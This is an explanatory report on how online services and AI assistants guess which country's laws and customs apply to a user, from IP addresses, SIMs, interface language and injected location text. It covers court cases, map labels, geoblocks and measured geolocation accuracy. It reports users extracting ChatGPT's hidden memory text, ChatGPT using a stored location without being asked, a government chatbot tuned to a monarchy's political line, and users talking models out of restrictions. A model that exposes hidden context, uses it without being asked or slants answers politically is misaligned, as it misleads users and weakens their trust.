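# Inferring a user's normative community from language, location and account signals

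## What does it mean to guess whose norms apply to a user?

Online services and AI assistants adapt to the places where people use them. A shop hides goods that the buyer's country bans, a weather page switches between Celsius and Fahrenheit, a map draws a disputed border differently for readers on either side of it, and an assistant asked about a family quarrel relies on some view of what children owe their parents. To do this well, a service needs to know whose rules and habits are relevant to the user. It can rarely find this out, so it usually guesses a country from an internet address, a phone number or the language of the menus, and assumes that country's rules and habits apply.

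A service that guesses whose norms apply to a user is trying to identify the user's normative community, a group whose laws, conventions or moral expectations a person lives by or accepts. This can be a country, a church, a diaspora or a profession, and most people belong to several. In *Global Citizens and Family Relations*, a study of which law should govern families that span borders, Nishitani (2014) similarly writes that a sense of belonging can rest on ethnicity, language, religion, custom and much else, and that a person has several such identities at once, which change over a life. So even someone who knows a user well may be unable to name a single community whose norms apply.

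A guess at a user's country gives one answer to three questions: where the person is, whose law binds them there, and whose norms they live by. For a French citizen who has always lived in Lyon, the answer to all three is more or less "France", so combining them does little harm. An American who has settled in Istanbul is in Turkey and has to obey Turkish law, but still has to file a US tax return and may live by habits from Ohio, from a mosque in Istanbul, or both.

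A harder case is a woman from Kharkiv, a largely Russian-speaking city in eastern Ukraine, who fled the war and now lives in Berlin. She has a German internet address because she uses a German provider, and she has kept her Ukrainian phone number. Her phone and apps are in Russian, her first language. Each signal reflects something true about her, but the address points to Germany, the number to Ukraine and the interface language to Russia, the country whose army she fled.

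### Four kinds of norm

How much a wrong guess matters to her depends on what the service changes. Services localize at least four kinds of norm.

Law is the most familiar kind of norm. In August 1999, Amazon and Barnes & Noble stopped selling *Mein Kampf* to German customers after the Simon Wiesenthal Center warned the German justice ministry that the sales might be illegal (Le Menestrel, Hunter and de Bettignies, 2001, *Internet e-ethics in Confrontation with an Activists' Agenda*). Under a rule like that, the woman counts as a customer in Germany, whatever her passport or mother tongue.

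Conventions include units, date formats and forms of address. In Russia, children receive a patronymic, a middle name made from the father's first name and a suffix, as Max-EuP's *Law of Names* (2012) explains. Russian speakers use it with the first name to address someone politely. A form designed for Russian users may therefore ask for a patronymic, while a German form does not. Most mistakes about such conventions do little harm.

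Contested labels are place names and borders on which states disagree. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but most governments still regard it as Ukrainian, and a map has to place the border somewhere. If a service wrongly assumes that a user is Russian because her menus are in Russian, and so shows her Russia's version of the border, the mistake is not minor.

Moral defaults are what an adviser assumes unless told otherwise. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her widowed mother should move in with her or go into a care home. The assistant may assume that grown children should take their parents in, or that each generation should keep its own household. The law leaves the choice to her, and people within Germany, within Ukraine and within Russia disagree about it. Her country is therefore a poor guide to which assumption fits her, even when the service identifies it correctly.

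### From signal to norm setting

The process has three parts. A signal is a piece of data that a system reads to guess where a user is or belongs. The country guess is the country the system assigns on the strength of one or more signals. The norm setting is what the system then changes: a blocked topic, a place name, the tone of advice. The usual signals are these:

- The IP address, the numerical address of an internet connection, which a service can look up in a database that maps ranges of addresses to places (IP geolocation).
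- The phone number, whose prefix shows which country's numbering plan it comes from.
- The interface language, often as part of a locale, a setting that joins a language to a region, such as Portuguese as used in Brazil.
- The language in which the user writes.
- The stated country, which the user names in a profile, a form or a message.
- The account history, such as the country of sign-up, past logins, payment cards and delivery addresses.
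- The injected location, which a service adds to the text that a language model receives, usually without the user seeing it.

Errors can enter at every step. The signal itself may be misleading. A VPN relays a user's traffic, so a website receives the relay's address instead of the user's, and people may keep a phone number for decades after moving to another country. Even when the signal is accurate, the system may infer the wrong country from it because its database is out of date or because it assumes that only Russians speak Russian. When signals conflict, the rule for choosing between them may select the wrong one. The step from country to setting can also fail. A service that correctly places a user in Germany may still misread German law, or apply a majority custom to someone who has never followed it.

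These failures involve two errors that need different repairs. A system can place a person in the wrong country, or it can get the country right and still apply the wrong norms. A better address database helps only with the first error. The two can even cancel out. If a map service infers from the woman's phone number that she is in Ukraine, it is wrong about her location but probably draws Crimea as she would. A high score for guessing countries therefore doesn't show how often users get norms that fit them.

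### LICRA v. Yahoo!

The practice entered the law through a French case. In February 2000 Marc Knobel, a Paris researcher who tracked neo-Nazi groups for the Wiesenthal Center, searched the auction pages of yahoo.com and found about 800 Nazi items for sale. The French anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF sued Yahoo!. Displaying such objects was an offence in France but legal in the United States, where Yahoo! had its servers. On 22 May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered the company to make access to the sales impossible, and its lawyers answered that no technique could do that. Jerry Yang, a founder of Yahoo!, told a French newspaper that the request to filter by nationality was "very naïve". Gomez then asked three experts how far the company could comply: François Wallon, Ben Laurie and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers.

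The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November, reproduces the panel's findings. The panel estimated that some 70% of users in France had an address that a specialist firm could correctly identify as French. The French association of access providers had told the panel that 20.57% of connections ran through providers whose addresses did not show up as French, and that its members served 87% of people who went online from home. Multiplying the remaining 79.43% by 87% gives 69%, which is very likely where most of the estimate came from, though the panel did not show the calculation. Laurie and Wallon said that they had also drawn on personal experience. The findings include no test on users whose real location the panel knew.

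Most of the misses came from how providers ran their networks. AOL's French customers appeared to websites to be in Virginia, where the network operator had its headquarters. Large companies' private networks had a similar effect, and some users hid their location with "anonymizer" sites, which worked much like VPNs.

For these ambiguous addresses, Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users to declare their nationality on their honour and storing the answer in a cookie. They expected address lookup and declaration together to achieve a success rate "approaching 90%". That would require about two in three of the people the lookup missed to answer truthfully, and the findings contain no evidence that they would. The commonly repeated figures of 70% and 90% are therefore both genuine, but only as estimates. Le Menestrel and colleagues give "up to 80 percent" as the share the experts thought identifiable,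 which fits the figure for the association's own members better than the panel's figure for all users in France.

Cerf dissented from the proposal. He wrote that users could lie, that many regarded both the question and the cookie as an invasion of privacy, and that a French order would end up obliging people all over the world to say where they were. Gomez replied that Cerf had accepted the report's proportions at the hearing. He added that Yahoo! already showed French-language banners to visitors from France, so it was guessing countries for its advertisers. That proves the technique existed, but it is weaker evidence that the technique was good enough, since a misdirected banner does little harm, while a wrong guess under the order either hid lawful pages from someone or let an offence through.

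Laurie published an apology almost immediately. He called the solution "half-assed and trivially avoidable" (quoted by Le Menestrel and colleagues) and considered the percentages guesswork. But he did not conclude that the judge had got the law wrong. He thought an imperfect filter helps people who want to obey the law, while others will get around it as they get around other laws.

The case involves a confusion between nationality and location that matters more now than the percentages do. According to the panel, Yahoo! had to know both the "geographical origin and nationality" of its visitors, and had to block people who were French or who were connecting from France. A French citizen in New York belongs only to the first group and an American student in Paris only to the second, and an IP address does not establish citizenship. Gomez nevertheless held that declaring a nationality "in effect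 amounts to a declaration of the surfer's geographical origin". He added that the company could check delivery addresses, which is sensible, and that it could get "additional nationality information" from the language version of the browser. That reasoning would wrongly classify a Montrealer with a French-language browser as French, and the woman in Berlin as Russian. Gomez told an interviewer the following year that the issue was strictly geographical, and that even an American in France would be breaking French law.

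In January 2001 Yahoo! announced that it was removing nearly all Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, so it did not have to guess whose norms applied to each user. The dispute over the order continued in the American courts. *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a case record from the United Nations' crime office (UNODC), lists a November 2001 district court ruling that the French orders violated the First Amendment and were unenforceable. It also lists an August 2004 appeal decision that reversed this ruling on the ground that the district court had no jurisdiction over the two associations.

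### Nationality, domicile and habitual residence

Judges have long faced the same choice in family cases. When a Moroccan couple living in France wants a divorce, the court has to apply either French or Moroccan law, so it needs a test of where the couple belongs. Pfeiffer, writing on European family and succession law, lists three traditional options: nationality, domicile and residence.

Nationality is citizenship. Domicile, the usual test in common-law countries, is roughly a person's permanent home. It depends partly on what the person intends and partly on legal fictions, such as the rule that a child takes a parent's domicile. Habitual residence is the place where someone's life is actually centred. *Habitual Residence* (Baetge, 2012) lists what European courts weigh: how long and why the person has stayed, family and friends, housing, schooling, work, knowledge of the language, and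 dealings with the authorities. As a rule of thumb, German and Austrian courts accept six months as enough. A person can be habitually resident in a country without permission to live there.

The tests cover different people. Nationality includes an emigrant who left at the age of three and excludes a foreigner who has lived in the country for forty years. Habitual residence does the opposite. Domicile can include or exclude either of them, depending on whether they intend to go back. The woman in Berlin is Ukrainian by nationality, but her habitual residence is Germany, probably within months of her arrival. If she intends to return to Kharkiv when the war ends, an English court might still find that she is domiciled in Ukraine. None of the tests points to Russia. Language is one of the factors in habitual residence, but as evidence of how settled people are in the place where they live.

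The choice between the tests has always been partly political. *The Hague Conference*, a history of the body that drafts treaties in this field, reports that domicile was the prevailing test until the Italian jurist Pasquale Mancini made nationality the field's central principle in an 1851 speech, and that the first Hague Conventions followed him. Mancini assumed, as Nishitani observes, that a person's identity coincides with their nationality. A service that infers a country from a dialling code and then applies that country's customs makes much the same assumption on weaker evidence.

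Applying the law of the country where people live has also drawn criticism. In 1975 France put the divorces of foreign couples domiciled there under French law, partly to help them integrate. Morocco protested that this disregarded its citizens' religion and customs, and a 1981 treaty restored Moroccan law for them. In 1989 Japan kept its rule of applying the law of a person's nationality, out of respect for the identity of Korean and Chinese nationals who had lived there for decades.

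Europe has since moved towards habitual residence. On 1 May 2025, Germany began using it instead of nationality to decide which law governs personal names, a change that EAPIL's *An About-Face in the German Law of Names* (2025) describes as ground-breaking. Ukrainian law would ordinarily have governed the Berlin woman's surname in April 2025 and German law in May, though nothing about her had changed. Where nationality still decides and a person has two nationalities, German law applies the law of the country with which the person has the closest connection, including through "the course of his or her life" (English text from LawEuro's *Introductory Act to the Civil Code (IACC) German law*). But if one of the nationalities is German, it prevails, so if she naturalized and kept her Ukrainian passport, such a rule would treat her as German however she lived.

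Baetge notes that courts in some countries, including England, let the meaning of habitual residence vary with the purpose of the rule they are applying, so in marginal cases a person may count as resident for one purpose but not for another. A guess about a user's country may likewise be good enough for hiding an illegal auction listing but of no use for advising a daughter about her mother's care.

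## Which signals do deployed systems read, and what do they change?

Google Maps shows people in different countries different names for the same sea, and Google has published the signals that determine which name a person sees. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump said in his inauguration speech that he planned to rename the Gulf of Mexico. Within days, Google announced that Maps would show "Gulf of America" to users in the United States if the change became official (DW, *Gulf of America*, 2025). In February, the US government entered the new name in its register of place names, the Geographic Names Information System, and Google began changing its labels.

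Since then, Maps has shown three versions of the label. People in the United States see "Gulf of America", people in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else sees "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)", according to Michigan Public (2025). Google said that when countries disagree about an official name, its longstanding practice is to show users in each country the local name and everyone else both. Location therefore determines which name a user sees, but governments choose the names. A Texan who has always said "Gulf of Mexico" sees "Gulf of America", even though Google has identified his country correctly.

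The phone app works out a "country location" from data in the phone's operating system, including the SIM, the network and the locale, as Google explains in *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* These signals can point to different countries. The SIM, the card or chip that ties a phone to a mobile operator, shows where the user took out a contract. The network shows roughly where the phone is now, and the locale reflects the user's preferences. For example, a woman from Monterrey who spends a month in Houston may have a Mexican SIM and locale while her phone roams on an American network. Google does not say whether the app would follow the network and show her "Gulf of America", or follow the SIM and show the name she uses at home.

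Google would show the woman in Berlin the double label for the Gulf whichever of the three countries her signals point to it used. If a map drew Crimea's border differently for each country's users, the country it chose for her would determine whether she saw Russia's version.

On the web, Maps uses the region the user has selected in Google's Search settings, or the device's location if the user hasn't selected one. Google gives no reason for the difference, but an obvious one is that a web page cannot read a SIM card, and most laptops don't have one. Browsers do tell websites the user's preferred language, but Google apparently chose not to use it. An American living in Paris can select the United States and get the American label on her laptop, while on her phone, with a French SIM and a French network, she probably gets both names.

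### What ChatGPT receives about a user's location

A map can store three labels and pick one, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh. Its operator can therefore also give the model the user's apparent location and let the model determine how it affects the answer. Users found evidence that OpenAI does this with ChatGPT when they got the chatbot to print hidden text that the service adds to conversations.

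The first signs of location use came with ChatGPT's search feature in November 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, typed only "weather" and got a forecast for Half Moon Bay, California, where he lives, although he had never granted access to his location. OpenAI said on a help page that ChatGPT collected general location information from the IP address and might share it with outside search companies. Another user, Dominik Peters, got ChatGPT to print a time zone, a town (Nanterre, outside Paris) and an IP address. Willison never worked out how an IP address had reached the model.

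The clearest evidence is from the following spring, after OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory that drew on all of a user's past conversations. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) published ChatGPT's reply when he asked it to repeat everything under four headings word for word. The first entry under the heading for technical data about the user read "User is currently in United States", followed by a warning that this "may be inaccurate if, for example, the user is using a VPN". Other entries gave his device, the age of his account and his local hour (six). The warning suggests that the country came from his IP address, since a VPN changes that but not a phone's SIM or language.

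Another heading described him as "based in Half Moon Bay, California" and cited his mentions of the town in discussions of elections, restaurants and pelicans. ChatGPT was therefore receiving both a current country, which the service had guessed, and a home town, which it had gathered from his remarks. The two agreed in his case but often would not for an emigrant, and the text he published contained no instruction about which to prefer.

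The line about the country in the printout was very probably real, although chatbots can invent text of this sort. Willison argues that models are very reliable at repeating what is already in a conversation, and his printout contained details that a model could hardly guess, such as his app's build number. He also cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had concluded that OpenAI adds a summary of past conversations to each new one.

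Its current wording is harder to establish. The security writer Bruce Schneier reposted the list in June 2025 in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, and readers who tried the request reported different results in the comments. One wrote that same day that ChatGPT already refused it. Another still got an answer a week later, though it misdated one conversation by a year. A third reported in mid-July that ChatGPT now declined, saying that these were internal notes. The refusals show that ChatGPT stopped printing the text, but OpenAI may well have kept supplying it to the model.

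Willison also found a stored location affecting an answer. He uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it as a pelican. The picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT said he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the sign is stronger evidence because his request contained no place name. The influence of a stored location would be much harder to spot in an answer about a widowed mother's care.

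### What OpenAI allows localization to change

OpenAI has published more about what may vary by country in an answer than about how it identifies a user's country. Its main policy on the subject is *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026). The company wants its models to speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". It gives the example of a pilot in Estonia, where a version of ChatGPT for students uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

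In ChatGPT and its other direct-to-consumer products, OpenAI allows the wording and tone of answers to vary by country, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces the company to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The same disclosure rule applies to anything the company adds.

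Google's practice with place names would fit this rule poorly. The choice of name for the Gulf is arguably a matter of language, but telling Russian users that Crimea is simply part of Russia would change the balance of facts. The rule is even harder to apply to moral defaults. Whether grown children should take in a widowed parent is neither a question of tone nor a fact, so the rule doesn't settle whether ChatGPT may assume one answer in Ukraine and another in Germany. The stated wish to reflect local values suggests that it may.

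The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, bars localization from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Guidelines are the document's weakest defaults, which a model may drop because of context alone. Local custom can therefore override only guidelines, while legal requirements can override more. The February post omits the legal exception, though its promise to mark legally required omissions presupposes one.

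A wrong country guess can thus do the most damage where law is concerned, though OpenAI's promise to notify users when something is withheld helps. Suppose ChatGPT places a user in a country she left years ago and withholds something because of that country's law. The notice would at least show her that something is missing, and it might reveal the mistake. She would get no such notice if the guess changed only ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI also encourages, but does not require, outside developers who build on its models to follow these principles, so the promise may not cover their products.

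OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found that the "red-line principles", which include the localization clause, had not changed. He also found that the most binding level of rules now puts more weight on not "violating applicable laws". Which laws apply depends on where the user is, so this change also makes the guess about the user's country matter more.

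The new edition adds a default that the model should follow relevant social norms (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). To do that, the model needs some idea of which norms are relevant to the person it is answering. The edition also adds a section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It should distinguish what the user has told it from what it has inferred, and when something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

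A model that followed this section would not have painted the sign. It would also answer fully and accurately when a user asked how it had used context, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals of 2025. The Spec is stricter on disputed questions. Newsroom America reports that users and developers may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. By that standard, it should not give the woman in Berlin Moscow's view of Crimea just because her interface is in Russian.

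All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI argues in its announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Deciding whose customs apply to a user is often one of those situations.

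### Two versions of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). People familiar with the project said the two companies were tuning it for the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

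OpenAI officials told Semafor that that version is for the country's government to use. Semafor also reports that the company will go on offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, so the report does not mean that everyone in Dubai will get a chatbot with the monarchy's politics. According to Albergotti, the global version will work much as it does elsewhere, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI plans to adapt the answers and inform the user. In his hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law there. He does not report that ChatGPT shows such a message in the UAE or anywhere else.

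OpenAI does not have to guess which country users of the government version belong to, because the customer has chosen the norms in advance and the companies build them in by further training an existing model. It is less clear whether a chatbot with a political line complies with OpenAI's own rules. The ban on changing the balance of facts covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and a government deployment is not obviously one of them. The bans on manipulation and on eroding participation in civic processes apply to every deployment, explicitly including those for governments.

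For the global version, OpenAI does need to guess, and neither Albergotti nor the company's February post explains how it would do so. An IP address would be the natural signal for a rule that applies to everyone on Emirati territory, including the foreigners who make up most of the population. A phone number or billing address would pick out a different group of users.

OpenAI's later release notes refer to "UAE inference residency", a setting that keeps the computing behind the answers in the UAE and doesn't require inferring where the user is. A company in Abu Dhabi could use it for staff in London, for example. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, it noted that the setting did not support the new model, and that this restriction was "based on where inference runs, not your location", according to the copy kept in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

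### Grok's block on images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into the social network X. In January 2026 users were using it to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and on 14 January California announced an investigation, as PBS reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. X announced restrictions late the same day.

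X took two separate measures, which press reports partly confused. It stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this applied to all users everywhere. It also began to "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement that DW quotes. The Associated Press story that PBS carried applied the illegality condition to the editing ban as well. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a later summary, reports, as the statement does, that only the ban on generating images depends on location.

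Only the second measure requires guessing the user's country. Under it, the system refuses to produce the image where the law prohibits it. TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one place where the block applies. Services usually geoblock by IP address, but X did not specify a signal in its announcement of the measure.

The block raises a problem that place names do not. X checks the location of the person making the request, but the law mainly protects the person in the picture. Someone in a country without such a law can still request an image of a woman in London, and her country's law does not prevent it, even when X locates the user correctly. A worldwide ban does protect her, and it makes the user's location irrelevant, as Yahoo!'s removal of Nazi items did in 2001.

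Such rules also have to cover every way into the product. X had first restricted image editing to paying subscribers, but TechSpot found that this only blocked free users who asked Grok in public replies. Free users could still edit images on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the app.

### Three ways to apply a country guess

Google Maps uses a fixed rule, in which ordinary software reads the signals, chooses a country and looks up the label without a language model. X's geoblock probably uses a fixed rule too, as does censorship on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, which depends on the phone number behind an account. Fixed rules are fairly easy to test, because a tester can change only the SIM and see whether the label changes. They are also blunt, since the software has to choose one country even when the signals conflict. Google's double label for the Gulf would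 be a sensible fallback for users with conflicting signals, though Google has not said that it uses the label that way.

ChatGPT's line about the user's country is an injected location. Because the guess is written as text, it can include a warning, which a fixed rule could not use. But the text Willison extracted included no instructions for using the country. A model that reads "United States" might give temperatures in Fahrenheit, assume American law, lean towards American views on family life, or change nothing, and its behavior might vary from day to day. Measuring the effect requires many conversations with and without the line.

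A model can also react to cues when the service has not guessed the user's country. If a user writes in Russian, uses a patronymic or mentions her mosque, the model may adjust its advice in response. Because the company has not assigned her a country, she has no setting to correct and an auditor has no record to inspect. The sign in Willison's picture depended on both the service and the model. OpenAI's software had supplied the name of the town, and the model used it without being asked.

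It is not yet clear how OpenAI will implement the legal notices it plans for ChatGPT. The company could filter finished answers with separate software or instruct the model to withhold certain things. Albergotti points out that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can talk them out of restrictions, so an instruction would be more likely than a filter to let restricted material through.

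One conversation can involve all three. When the woman in Berlin asks ChatGPT a question in Russian, a filter may apply German law to the answer, an injected line may give the model Germany as her location, and the model may still respond to her Russian as if she lived in Moscow. If she then turns on a VPN with a relay in Canada, the filter will probably apply Canadian law and the injected line will probably give Canada as her location, but the language signal will stay the same.

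## How well does an IP address place a person, and what do VPNs do to it?

Every website receives its visitors' IP addresses because it needs them to send pages back, so it can guess the country even of someone who has no account. The guess is usually right. In the largest recent test, four well-known databases each put fewer than 1% of addresses in the wrong country. The databases are much less accurate for states and provinces, and when someone uses a VPN, they locate the VPN server instead of the person.

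### From an address to a place

An IP address does not encode a location, so geolocation databases have to predict one. Five regional registries allot addresses in blocks to internet providers, companies and universities, and they record who holds each block and in which country. The firms that build the databases start from these records, divide the addresses into ranges and assign one predicted place to each range. If a provider uses a range for customers all over Saxony, the database may list them all in Leipzig.

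A registry entry may reflect only where the holder has its head office, which is probably why AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia in 2000. So the firms also use lists that network owners publish of where they use each range (geofeeds), corrections from customers, and the names of routers, which often contain an abbreviation for a city. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on networks, tried to locate an address that belongs to the Russian provider Rostelecom. The address had no hostname, and a trace of the route ran from the United States through Germany into Russia and then ended. This is good evidence that the address is in Russia, but almost no evidence of which town it is in.

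Some firms also measure how long a machine takes to reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a machine that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Timing the replies from several known places narrows the area. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark, which must be roughly in Belgium. The method is less precise over longer distances, because cables take detours and busy routers add delay. The Rostelecom address took about 300 milliseconds to answer, which is too long to rule out any place on Earth.

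Phones on mobile networks are even harder to place. Carriers have far more subscribers than addresses, so they put many phones behind one public address (carrier-grade NAT). Phones hundreds of kilometres apart may then share an address, so no single location is right for all of them. According to the Internet Society, a non-profit, Africa and Asia have the most users per address.

### A test on 37,302 known locations

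Measuring how far off the databases are requires addresses whose true location is known. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues combined two collections of these in *Lost in the Prefix* (2026). RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report their coordinates, supplied 16,010 observations, mostly from Europe and North America. Giga, a United Nations project that runs speed tests in schools, supplied another 21,292 from 27 countries, including nearly all the mobile connections. Together they cover 175 countries. In March 2026 the team looked up each address in four databases and measured the distance between the predicted and true locations.

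| Database | Median error, fixed lines | Median error, mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km |
| MaxMind | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP | 16 km | 207 km |

The databases differ in accuracy on fixed lines but are almost equally bad on mobile networks, which suggests that the problem comes from the networks rather than any one firm's method. Some errors are also far larger than the median, and even on fixed lines the worst tenth ran to hundreds of kilometres.

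Nabi and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it misses by more than 100 km. By that standard the databases failed on 9% to 20% of observations in Europe and 8% to 22% in the Americas, depending on the database. The rates were 43% to 46% in Oceania, 53% to 61% in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa.

The results for countries are much better. Each database put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong country, and Asia had the fewest such mistakes despite its large distance errors. A database can misplace a phone in India by 200 km and still get the country right. In Europe and the Americas, the mistakes mostly involved neighbouring countries, such as German addresses listed in France.

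Errors were also clustered. MaxMind and IP2Location each assigned 167 observations from satellite connections in Fiji to the United States, probably because a satellite operator can route traffic through a ground station in another country. Since 1% of the sample is 373 observations, Fiji must account for more than two-fifths of all the wrong-country errors in those two databases. A service could therefore have a low worldwide error rate and still treat whole schools in Fiji as American.

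MaxMind publishes an accuracy radius with each predicted location, but the true location lay outside that radius in 51% of observations. In the worst tenth of cases, the error was at least ten times the radius. A service that used the radius to decide which predictions were too poor to use would therefore often accept ones it should reject.

Nabi and colleagues attribute the errors to address ranges that are too coarse. About 70% of the mobile ranges they could check spanned more than 100 km. In poorer regions, the databases also more often used ranges larger than the blocks that networks announce to one another for routing traffic. Coarse ranges explain the gap between regions well, but they explain the mobile errors less well. In three of the four databases, the mobile ranges that were finer than the routing blocks had the highest median errors, up to 353 km. They acknowledge that coarse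 ranges don't explain the whole mobile gap and also point to address sharing. If sharing is the main cause, finer ranges will not do much for phones, because the subscribers behind a single address are far apart.

Only 88 of the 175 countries had 20 observations or more, so the figure of under 1% is weak evidence about any one of the others. It also comes from schools, which stay in one place, and may not hold for people who travel. A phone roaming abroad usually sends its traffic through its home carrier, and websites then receive an address from the home country. The woman from Monterrey who spends a month in Houston would probably appear to be in Mexico whenever she is off Wi-Fi. The woman in Berlin has a German provider at home, so a database will almost certainly place her in Germany.

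### Bluesky's block in Mississippi

The weakness of IP location within countries matters because many laws apply to only part of a country. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court let a Mississippi law take effect that requires social networks to verify every user's age and to get parents' consent for minors. Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, decided it could neither build the checks nor risk fines of up to $10,000 per user. From 22 August it blocked all Mississippi IP addresses, as it announced in *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025).

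Bluesky's block on users in Mississippi also shut out people in other states. The Independent's *Bluesky blocks app in US state over new law* attributes this to mobile carriers that route their customers' traffic through Mississippi. Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, said the company was working on an update to its location detection.

Fixed lines were also placed in the wrong state. In *Problems accessing Bluesky social media in Shreveport with Comcast*, All-Souls-IT-Support (2025), a church volunteer in Shreveport, Louisiana, complained that the church's connection appeared to be in Bentonia, Mississippi, some 300 km away. A Comcast employee replied that outside companies map addresses to locations, and that the church would have to ask them to change its location. The employee also recommended a VPN, which the volunteer was already using. The VPN made the guess about which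 state's law applied more accurate, since the church was outside Mississippi.

The opposite error also occurred. *Bluesky Is Back for Mississippi Adults*, in the Mississippi Free Press, reports that Nic Nichols, who lives in Mississippi, found that Bluesky still worked on her phone when she switched from Wi-Fi to mobile data. Her carrier presumably gave her phone an address that the database listed in another state. A test that checked only the country would count this case as a success, along with the Louisiana fixed line that was wrongly subjected to Mississippi's law, because both addresses were correctly placed in the United States.

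These individual reports don't show how many people the block misplaced, but they fit the distances Nabi and colleagues measured. A median mobile error of around 200 km is more than half the width of Mississippi at its widest, so a database could hardly be reliable about which side of the state line a phone was on.

Bluesky reopened in Mississippi on 8 December 2025 for adults who prove their age with a credit card, a photo ID or part of their social security number. Someone in Louisiana whom Bluesky wrongly places in Mississippi can now presumably use the app again, but has to hand over personal details that Bluesky doesn't require from other users in Louisiana.

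Other small services face the same laws with less information. Dreamwidth, a blogging site, tells its users that it doesn't know which state they live in and can't afford a database to find out. Its provider does the blocking. A paid database would not help much with phones. Nabi and colleagues compared IP2Location's free database with its commercial one and found that the median error fell only from 19 km to 17 km over all connections and stayed at 186 km on mobile networks.

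### What a website receives from a VPN user

When someone visits a website through a VPN, the address lookup gives a place for the relay. Three places can then differ: where the user is, which country she picked in the VPN app, and where the relay's machine stands. Her other signals, including her device's time zone, usually stay as they were, so a service that compares them with the address can often notice a mismatch, although it can't tell from the mismatch alone which signal to believe. (Some relays, such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay, hide the address but keep the user's rough location.)

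The low error rate in the study by Nabi and colleagues does not cover these users. To be sure where each address really was, the team excluded any that appeared at more than one school or on more than one measuring device, because it probably belonged to a VPN or to a carrier that shares addresses. This was sensible for testing a database, but it also removed the people whose addresses most often give the wrong location, and perhaps the worst mobile cases too.

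VPNs can easily cause more location errors than everything else combined. Suppose 5% of a service's users in some country connect through relays abroad, and the database places 1% of everyone else in the wrong country. About 6% of users are then misplaced, roughly five out of six of them because of VPNs. Fixing every database error would only lower the total to 5%.

People's reasons for using a VPN should affect what the service does next. Many Russians use one because their country blocks many social platforms, the researcher Philipp Darius told Euronews (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *'Based in Russia'*). Tedium (2025) reports that VPNs surged in popularity in the United Kingdom because of the Online Safety Act, which requires age checks for adult material. The Mississippi Free Press interviewed six Mississippi users, four of whom turned to a VPN during Bluesky's block of the state. Other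 people use VPNs to watch films that a streaming service offers only abroad.

In most of these cases the user wants to escape one set of norms without adopting another country's. A Russian who reads the news through a relay in Ireland may be glad to see pages her government blocks, but advice about Irish employment law would be useless to her. An emigrant, by contrast, may pick a relay in her home country to watch its television.

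### Where VPN traffic comes out

A VPN server may not be where the company says it is. Weinberg and colleagues discovered this by accident when they bought VPN access to study censorship from inside a country known for it and could not reproduce what volunteers there had reported. They then tested 2,269 servers that seven companies advertised in 222 countries and territories. One company claimed to have servers in North Korea, Vatican City and Pitcairn Island.

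About 90% of the servers ignored ordinary timing requests, so the team timed connections through each server to machines in known places, allowing for the time taken to reach the server itself. The advertised country was credible for 989 servers, uncertain for 642 and false for 638. In 401 of the false cases, the server wasn't even on the advertised continent. Most of the misplaced servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Czech Republic and the United States.

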